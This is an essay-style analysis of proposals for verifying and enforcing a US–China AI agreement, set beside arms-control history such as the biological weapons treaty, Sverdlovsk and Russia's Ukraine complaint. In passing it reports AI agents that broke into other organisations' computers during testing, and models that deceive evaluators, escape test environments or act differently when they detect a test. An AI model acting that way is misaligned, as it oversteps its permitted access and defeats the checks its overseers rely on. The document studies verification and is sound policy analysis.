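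Both governments talk as if coming second would be unacceptable. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a line in China's latest five-year plan about seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. A government that expects the winner's advantage to last has little reason to fear punishment for cheating, because it expects to have won before any punishment comes.

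Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal shows how much damage this belief can do. In the earlier invented example, a deal saved 4 out of 20, and A had to catch cheating at least 11 per cent of the time.

Now suppose both believe that the winner takes everything permanently. A newly armed B could expect all 20 instead of 16, so its gain from the weapon rises from 10 to 14. A expects to win the race, so it values racing at 12 instead of 10, and a deal saves only 2. The detection rate needed to sustain a deal rises to about 55 per cent. If A is slightly more confident of winning and values racing at 13, even certain detection cannot sustain the deal.

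The belief can have this effect even if it is false. Chinese models have made major advances despite American restrictions on chips, which suggests that a lead in AI can be hard to keep. But that is weak evidence about future systems that might improve themselves.

### What American officials say

At the United Nations in September 2025, the United States rejected international oversight of AI. That same month, Trump promised the UN an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. He still held this position on oversight on 19 November 2026, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

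David Sacks, one of Trump's top AI advisers, made a more specific objection that September. He said China had already rejected a slowdown, and that the United States could not check Chinese promises about AI as it had checked Soviet promises about nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

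Sacks is right that nobody could check a vague promise to slow down, and that China might hide a site with 10,000 chips. But satellites can detect the largest data centres, and inspectors could count the chips in them with existing methods. He also makes Cold War verification sound easier than it was, since American officials in 1963 could not be sure of detecting every underground nuclear test.

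Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, sounds more favourable to openness. In September he called it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. He has also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These positions are compatible if transparency means warning each other about accidents, which would not slow either country down, but they would be harder to reconcile if it meant opening American data centres.

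### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the pressure for verification comes from the companies that inspectors would visit. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked for pacing tools in July 2026. These tools would give governments a way to slow AI development, but governments would still have to agree on a pace.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in an essay on 12 September, calling for slower development. He wrote that slowing it worldwide would require cooperation with China. The China analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the domestic part of the plan would place an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the developer would have to pass a checkpoint.

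In the essay, Amodei also called for slowing China down by keeping the restrictions on chip sales, preventing the theft of model weights and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. He believed a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger.

Combining the two has a logic, because a country with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken. But China would have to accept a speed limit while the United States tried to keep it behind. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Zhao points out that the ministry was answering Amodei's description of China and took no position on evaluators or checkpoints. Its reply is therefore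 poor evidence that China would refuse either in a more balanced agreement.

Embedded evaluators would not by themselves reassure Beijing. An American evaluator could tell the American government whether a company was following the rules, but Chinese officials would have to take that government's word. They would want to choose some of the evaluators or repeat the tests, and the evaluators would then start to look like foreign inspectors.

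The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to discuss pacing AI development when they met that September. It argued that AI safety work needed time more than anything else, and that the two governments could provide it by acting together. Amodei told CBS that a joint speed limit was a long-term goal and would probably be very difficult to agree on.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

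Chinese officials worry about many of the same dangers. A national standards committee, TC260, published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2026. Zhao says it covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and that it asks developers to validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to keep watching a training run.

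China's binding rules apply when a company offers AI to the public. Regulators can inspect the company's training data and algorithms, and some companies must pass a security assessment before launch. Zhao thinks the rules work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because publishing the weights may not clearly count as offering a service.

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which is a kind of openness. American officials can download these models and test them without asking permission. But the weights do not show how much compute went into a model or whether its developer has a stronger, unreleased one. The Chinese government also has powers over its own companies, but this does not show that it would let foreigners use similar powers.

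Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control and that no country should develop it alone. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Neither Xi's statements nor the new organization commits China to letting a rival check its data centres. Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

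Chinese scholars have been more direct about verification. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy complains that American talk of safety has become mixed up with shutting out competitors. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing sees a test designed around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington sees a Chinese safety pledge that nobody can check as worthless, however sincere.

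Dong proposes building ways to check before the two countries trust each other. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat. Tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and cryptography would keep the weights and data secret. Dong admits that the two countries would still argue about where to draw the red lines and where the test data came from. Models also change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so Dong wants continuous checks that both countries design together.

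The article was one scholar's proposal, not a government offer, and it does not say whether China should admit inspectors or limit training compute. But it contradicts the assumption that verification is only an American demand.

### Three meetings and an incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Chinese officials said that the two countries had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington issued no matching statement at the time.

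On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's state news agency called the talks frank and constructive but did not mention any such agreement, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the AI talks did not cover controls on chip exports. Leaving these out removed the issue most likely to make the talks fail, but it was also the issue China cared about most.

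When Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. They said the next exchange would be by November. War on the Rocks points out that the arrangements included no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either side's research. It classes them as confidence-building measures.

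The channel could still be useful. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how one government could assure the other that a similar incident was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would let a government explain that an agent had acted on its own, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The other side would need evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions that the first government could not have altered afterwards, so even an exchange about accidents may need some verification.

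Both governments would also have to find out what was happening in their own laboratories. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that no American federal law required companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the main American testing centre had an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. It adds that China had more power over its companies but divided it among several agencies, and that many of its best technical experts worked at institutes with no right to demand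 access to a model.

This would be a problem for the reference agreement too, because a government cannot declare every large training run to its rival if its companies do not have to report them.

Two months after the September summit, the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The accord was an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains that included a promise to cooperate against smuggling. China objected to such closed groupings. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips.

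Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is less specific. In it, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

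The promise resembles one the two countries made in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. It may help establish a norm, but neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping it. An officer who spends two seconds approving each target a computer suggests is still involved in the decision, and a foreign observer could not tell how carefully the officer had considered each one.

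The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, which might count as the exchange due by November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session where officials compared their testing methods. The two presidents were expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Samm Sacks, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argued before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible and was not necessary yet. She thought it would be enough for the leaders to create political room by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries. The meetings succeeded by that modest standard, but by early December neither government had publicly offered to let the other check anything.

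### A joint paper on verification

Experts from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019 (Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). In such meetings, which diplomats call Track II, participants can explore ideas without committing their governments to them.

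On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published the paper on verification by Shih and colleagues. Its 12 authors draw lessons from past cooperation between countries and describe three complementary approaches to checking claims about AI:

- **Oversight-based verification.** Inspectors and outside evaluators seem to belong here.
- **Proof-based verification.** Zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest example among the methods already described.
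- **Infrastructure-based verification.** This would seem to cover equipment attached to chips, cables and power supplies.

The approaches complement each other because they tend to fail in different ways. An inspector can see that nobody has tampered with a cable but not what a chip is calculating. A proof can confirm the calculation, but a state relying on proofs alone would miss a second building full of chips.

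Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and discussion with companies and governments. The paper is useful evidence that Chinese and American researchers can describe the problem in the same terms, but much weaker evidence of what their governments would sign.

They also want research on verification methods that both countries would trust. American chips with hidden reporting features would not reassure China, and Chinese monitoring boxes would not be welcome in an American data centre. If engineers from both countries designed the equipment together and each side could take it apart, neither would have to rely on the other's word. The engineers could do much of this work on test machines, without exposing a real laboratory.

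The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, suggests that the two countries also share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. This would help both prevent accidents, but it is riskier than building a tamper-proof box together, because the tests could spread dangerous knowledge or help a developer train a model to pass them. Carnegie therefore proposes limited sharing, with official talks for the sensitive parts and Track II meetings for the rest.

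### Does trust have to come first?

George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, said after the New York talks that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built" (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After Shenzhen he suggested starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. Dong thinks checking should come first, because it reduces the need for trust. Amodo similarly argues that verification would let the two countries pace AI "without having to naively trust one another".

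A simple calculation shows how far checking can replace trust. Suppose state A will sign an agreement with state B only if it expects a net gain. In this example, which uses invented numbers, A gains 1 if B complies, loses 4 if B cheats undetected, and loses 0.2 if it catches B cheating early.

| A's estimate that B will comply | How often A must catch cheating |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | A would sign without monitoring |
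| 75 per cent | At least 26 per cent of the time |
| 50 per cent | At least 79 per cent of the time |
| 10 per cent | Even perfect detection is not enough |

In this example, monitoring changes A's decision only when A puts the chance of compliance between about 17 and 80 per cent. Below that range, A expects to waste its time even if it catches every violation. The calculation leaves out deterrence. B is less likely to cheat if it expects A to notice, which makes monitoring more valuable.

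This fits Vaynman's argument that rivals tend to reach agreement when they become less sure about each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did before their missile treaty of 1987. So Chen asks for too much if he means trust must come before any serious agreement. Dong's sequence works only if each government already thinks the other might comply.

Some American officials may fall below that range. On 8 September three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. An American official who believes the accusation will expect Chinese inspectors to steal more, and may also doubt any promise China makes about training runs.

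Better equipment would reduce the fear of exposing secrets more than the fear that the other side will exploit the agreement. Lawfare suggests that privacy-preserving computation could let the United States and China verify a treaty without giving up their secrets, though the available proofs are still too slow for a large training run. Even with a perfect proof, China's leaders would still wonder whether the United States would lift its chip controls if they complied, or use the agreement to stay ahead. Similarly, New START's inspection rules did not help once Russia no longer wanted American inspectors.

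Harack and colleagues point out that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states can verify it. That could leave Washington and Beijing stuck, because officials who say verification is impossible have a reason not to negotiate, and governments that are not negotiating have little reason to fund verification research. Joint work on test equipment is a cheap way to break this deadlock, because it would show both governments what they could check before either had to decide whether to trust the other with a real data centre.

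## What happens once a breach is suspected?

If Washington and Beijing did accept monitoring, and American equipment detected an undeclared training run in China, the United States would still have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought negotiators neglected this stage. In 1961, when most of the debate about a nuclear test ban concerned how to detect explosions, he published an article titled "After Detection—What?"

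Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat will think about what happens after its rivals find out. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that even excellent inspections will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé had listed the possible reactions a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might respond politically, rebuild its forces to the level they would have reached without the agreement, or go beyond it.

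Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". Sanctions would worry cautious cheats more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect other policies. Rebuilding its forces would not deter much either, because a cheat would gain an advantage if it escaped detection and would only be back where it started if caught. He therefore wanted countries to show that they would punish a violation, even if that meant higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race.

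A simple example shows why willingness to punish matters so much. Suppose a secret weapon is worth 10 to a state that cheats, its rival detects cheating 90 per cent of the time, and punishment removes the gain and adds a penalty. If the rival always punishes the cheating it detects, a penalty of just over 1 is enough to deter cheating. If the state expects punishment after only one detection in five, the penalty has to exceed about 46. Perfect detection would reduce that figure only to 40, but doubling the chance that detection leads to punishment would reduce it to about 18.

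Coe and Vaynman leave this problem out of their model, in which a state caught cheating automatically loses its reward for complying. An agreement that gives its members something valuable is therefore easier to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives its members little that other countries could take away.

### From a signal to a penalty

A government that detects something suspicious has to get through four steps before the violator pays for it. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 illustrates them:

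1. **Attribution.** Investigators establish what happened and who was responsible. At Sverdlovsk, they had to find out whether the anthrax came from infected meat or a military laboratory.
2. **A judgement of compliance.** Governments decide whether the act broke a specific promise. A leak from a laboratory would not by itself have shown whether the staff were making a weapon or testing a vaccine.
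3. **Publication.** The accuser shows other countries enough evidence to persuade them.
4. **A penalty.** Somebody imposes a cost that the violator fears more than it values the weapon.

The American government was stuck at the first step for 13 years, and it never obtained a penalty.

Published evidence may not persuade others even when the accuser is sure of its case. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would regard as "authoritative and impartial", but Roberts found that many of America's allies doubted American evidence. The Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and then could not persuade critics that the factory had made weapons. Both cases came before the mistaken claims about Iraq. Roberts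 also suspected that some allies found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

Countries that do not feel threatened by a breach have little reason to act on it. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern states took limited interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, while East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

### Evidence too secret to publish

The best evidence of a breach is often the hardest to publish, because publishing it can reveal the source. If the CIA had published an intercepted message in 1963 to prove a secret Soviet nuclear test, the Soviets would have had a reason to switch to land lines. Similarly, under an AI agreement, if state B learned about a secret training run from an engineer at the site, publishing the details might expose the engineer.

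In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal what they know about violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international organisation that can keep secrets can help by studying the intelligence and acting on it without passing it on. Using new data on what states told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, which may explain part of the fall.

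Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this solution gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the organisation and conflicts with the ideal of openness. An accused state also cannot answer evidence it has not seen. And if an agency works closely with spies, countries may treat its inspectors as spies, as Iraq did with some reason. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the intelligence services and the inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

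Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that states sometimes also stay silent because exposing one violation can lead to more. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and that nobody will think much worse of them for it, or they may feel threatened by the violation and arm in response. Declassified documents suggest that American leaders understood this. They tended to hide another country's nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and likely to make others follow, and to publicise it when they thought pressure might work. But if a government often conceals violations, other countries may lose confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

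### What the biological weapons treaty provides

The Biological Weapons Convention has two procedures for a suspected breach. Under the first, in Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems. In 1986 they agreed that any member could call a meeting of all members for this purpose. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The members who reviewed the case could not reach a definite conclusion.

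Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention allows a member to complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, even though it comes before any investigation. Every member of the convention promises to cooperate with any investigation that the Council starts, but any permanent member of the Council can veto one. The article sets no penalty for a breach.

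The UN Secretary-General has a separate power, dating from the 1980s, to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. When a UN member reports an attack, the Secretary-General can send experts from a list of government nominees without a vote in the Security Council. The power covers only the use of weapons, so it would not have allowed an inspection of a secret Soviet weapons factory. Yassif, Korol and Kane, in their essay on deterring biological weapons in the NTI's collection, count three uses of the procedure, all for chemical weapons.

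None of these arrangements clearly covers an outbreak of unknown origin. The World Health Organization would probably arrive first, but it is strongest at handling natural disease, and it is unclear how far it would go in investigating an accident or an attack. A government that wanted the Secretary-General to investigate would have to allege deliberate use, which takes strong evidence. The NTI has therefore proposed a small permanent team in the Secretary-General's office, called the Joint Assessment Mechanism, to study such outbreaks. The team's main advantage is that it could begin an inquiry without one government accusing another.

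### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

In March 2022, about two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia told the Security Council that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief replied that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme there. The United States had openly funded work at Ukrainian laboratories for years, under a programme to secure dangerous organisms left from the Soviet period and detect outbreaks.

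Russia then requested a consultative meeting under Article V of the convention, which members held in Geneva from 26 August to 9 September. Russia presented documents about the laboratories, and the United States and Ukraine answered its questions. Few countries supported the accusation. Decisions required consensus, so the meeting ended without a finding for either side.

In October Russia lodged the first complaint any member had made under Article VI. It proposed that the Security Council set up a commission of the Council's own members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

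Russia's evidence was weak. Its documents showed American funding and collections of dangerous organisms, but the United States had not hidden the funding, and public health laboratories need such organisms too. Russia would also have had a seat on the commission, judging a country it had invaded. Still, there were no independent inspectors who could have examined the laboratories and cleared Ukraine, so the accusation stayed formally unresolved.

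That suited Russia, whether or not its officials believed the charge. An accusation can help to justify a war, discredit a rival's research and distract from the accuser's own laboratories. It is easy to make, and it is nearly impossible for the accused to prove that a weapon does not exist. Raising the charge through official procedures also gets it a hearing that it would not get as a rumour.

Making complaints harder to lodge would also hinder countries with honest suspicions. A permanent team of investigators would help more, because it could settle sincere suspicions and would make false accusations riskier to make. But Russia could still reject the team's findings, and few investigators could work safely in a war zone.

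### How much warning would an AI agreement need?

Russia's complaint about Ukraine took nearly eight months to get from the first accusation in the Security Council to the vote. In the reference agreement on AI, state A's hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete an undeclared training run in 116 days, about half that time. If state B found the site on day 60 of the run, it would have eight weeks to confirm the breach and stop the run.

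A could also cheat openly, by expelling the monitors and using its declared chips. A site as large as Colossus 2, the American data centre, could complete a run ten times as large in just over eight days. B would know immediately but would have almost no time to respond.

However, A may not benefit from the breach as soon as the training run ends. It would still have to test the model and turn it into something useful. Designing and building better weapons could take years, but if the model could speed up AI research, A's lead might start growing within weeks. Nobody knows which is more likely, so negotiators cannot say with confidence how much warning they need.

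They also have to consider how quickly B could respond in kind. Under the reference agreement, B keeps its own chips, so it could begin a matching run within days. If B mainly fears falling behind, a matching run may be enough to protect it, provided the two were nearly level to begin with. But if B fears that the model could escape control, training a second one would only add to the danger.

Scher and colleagues have the second fear. Their draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and they call the time between starting to build it and succeeding "breakout time". Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against this because it would end the useful work that existing models do, and because they think states can track chips and check how owners use them.

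### Enforcement in the draft treaty

The draft replaces the slow procedures of older treaties with deadlines measured in hours and days.

| Stage | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| A member raises a concern | The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days |
| Challenge inspection | If the Executive Council agrees by consensus, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours |
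| Finding of a violation | The council can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions |
| Last resort | A member may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities |
| Withdrawal | A state must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters |

A serious weakness of the inspection rule is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. They would be the council's first members, and the article on inspections makes no exception for when one of them is the suspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote blocks it.

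By contrast, a member with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence could attack without the approval of the council, which would review the attack afterwards. So China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American air strike on it. The attacker would have to announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but the draft does not require it to publish its evidence. Other countries might then have the same doubts they had about the factory in Sudan. A false alarm would also do much more harm if it led to a bombing raid.

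Scher and colleagues would allow force only after diplomacy had failed, except in an emergency. They think leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to act, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. This is plausible if the United States and China are jointly threatening a smaller country. It is much less plausible if one of them would have to bomb the other, because both have nuclear weapons. Under the draft, members should not treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a government under attack may not accept that the attack was measured.

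Using force against a suspected breach can damage monitoring. Inspectors had less access to Iraq after it was bombed in 1998, and to Iran after its nuclear sites were bombed in 2025. An attack on a data centre might destroy the chips that a rival state knew about and make the rest harder to find.

The withdrawal rule depends on the same threat. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI clusters. The switches would work faster than sanctions, but each country would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

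### Deterrence by transparency, attribution and accountability

Yassif, Korol and Kane believe nobody can reliably stop a wealthy state from acquiring the means to make biological weapons, so they would try to make the weapons not worth having. Better transparency would calm mistaken fears and occasionally expose a violation. Better attribution would convince governments that investigators could trace an attack or an accidental release back to them, and accountability would convince them that they would then face consequences.

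The case for combining these is that a failure in one weakens the others. If each works 70 per cent of the time and a violator faces consequences only when all three succeed, it will face them in about 34 per cent of cases. Perfecting one would raise that to 49 per cent, while improving all three to 80 per cent would raise it to 51 per cent.

Accountability is the least developed part of the response to a suspected breach. Yassif, Korol and Kane point out that no international system defines what should happen to a country that develops or uses biological weapons. The record on chemical weapons is discouraging. The Security Council created a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but its mandate lapsed after Russia vetoed the renewal. At least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. Two years later,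 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with the same type of agent. Russia denied responsibility both times. If it was responsible, it apparently tolerated the first penalty, as Iklé predicted some violators would.

Yassif, Korol and Kane therefore want penalties that no single country can block. Governments would agree in advance how to match violations with responses, which would range from political isolation and sanctions to military action in the most extreme cases. They would also share information about those responsible, as 40 countries and the European Union already do for chemical weapons.

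The main attraction of a coalition like this is that it can act without the Security Council. But it can also act on bad evidence, and the target will call it partisan, so it would need independent investigators even more than the Council does. Attribution works better against a state that uses a weapon than against one that only stores it. In the same collection, Gregory Lewis argues that attribution could be only a partial deterrent, and Amanda Moodie Muldowney warns that it has negative consequences for the victim and the international community as well as the violator.

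The proposal would probably do most to discourage a deniable attack by a country that depends on trade with the coalition. It would do less about a secret stockpile in a great power. It is also harder to apply to an AI agreement between the United States and China, because no outside coalition could easily punish either of them. Each would have to rely mainly on penalties it could impose alone and quickly, such as cutting off technology, ending the exchange of information or starting its own training run.
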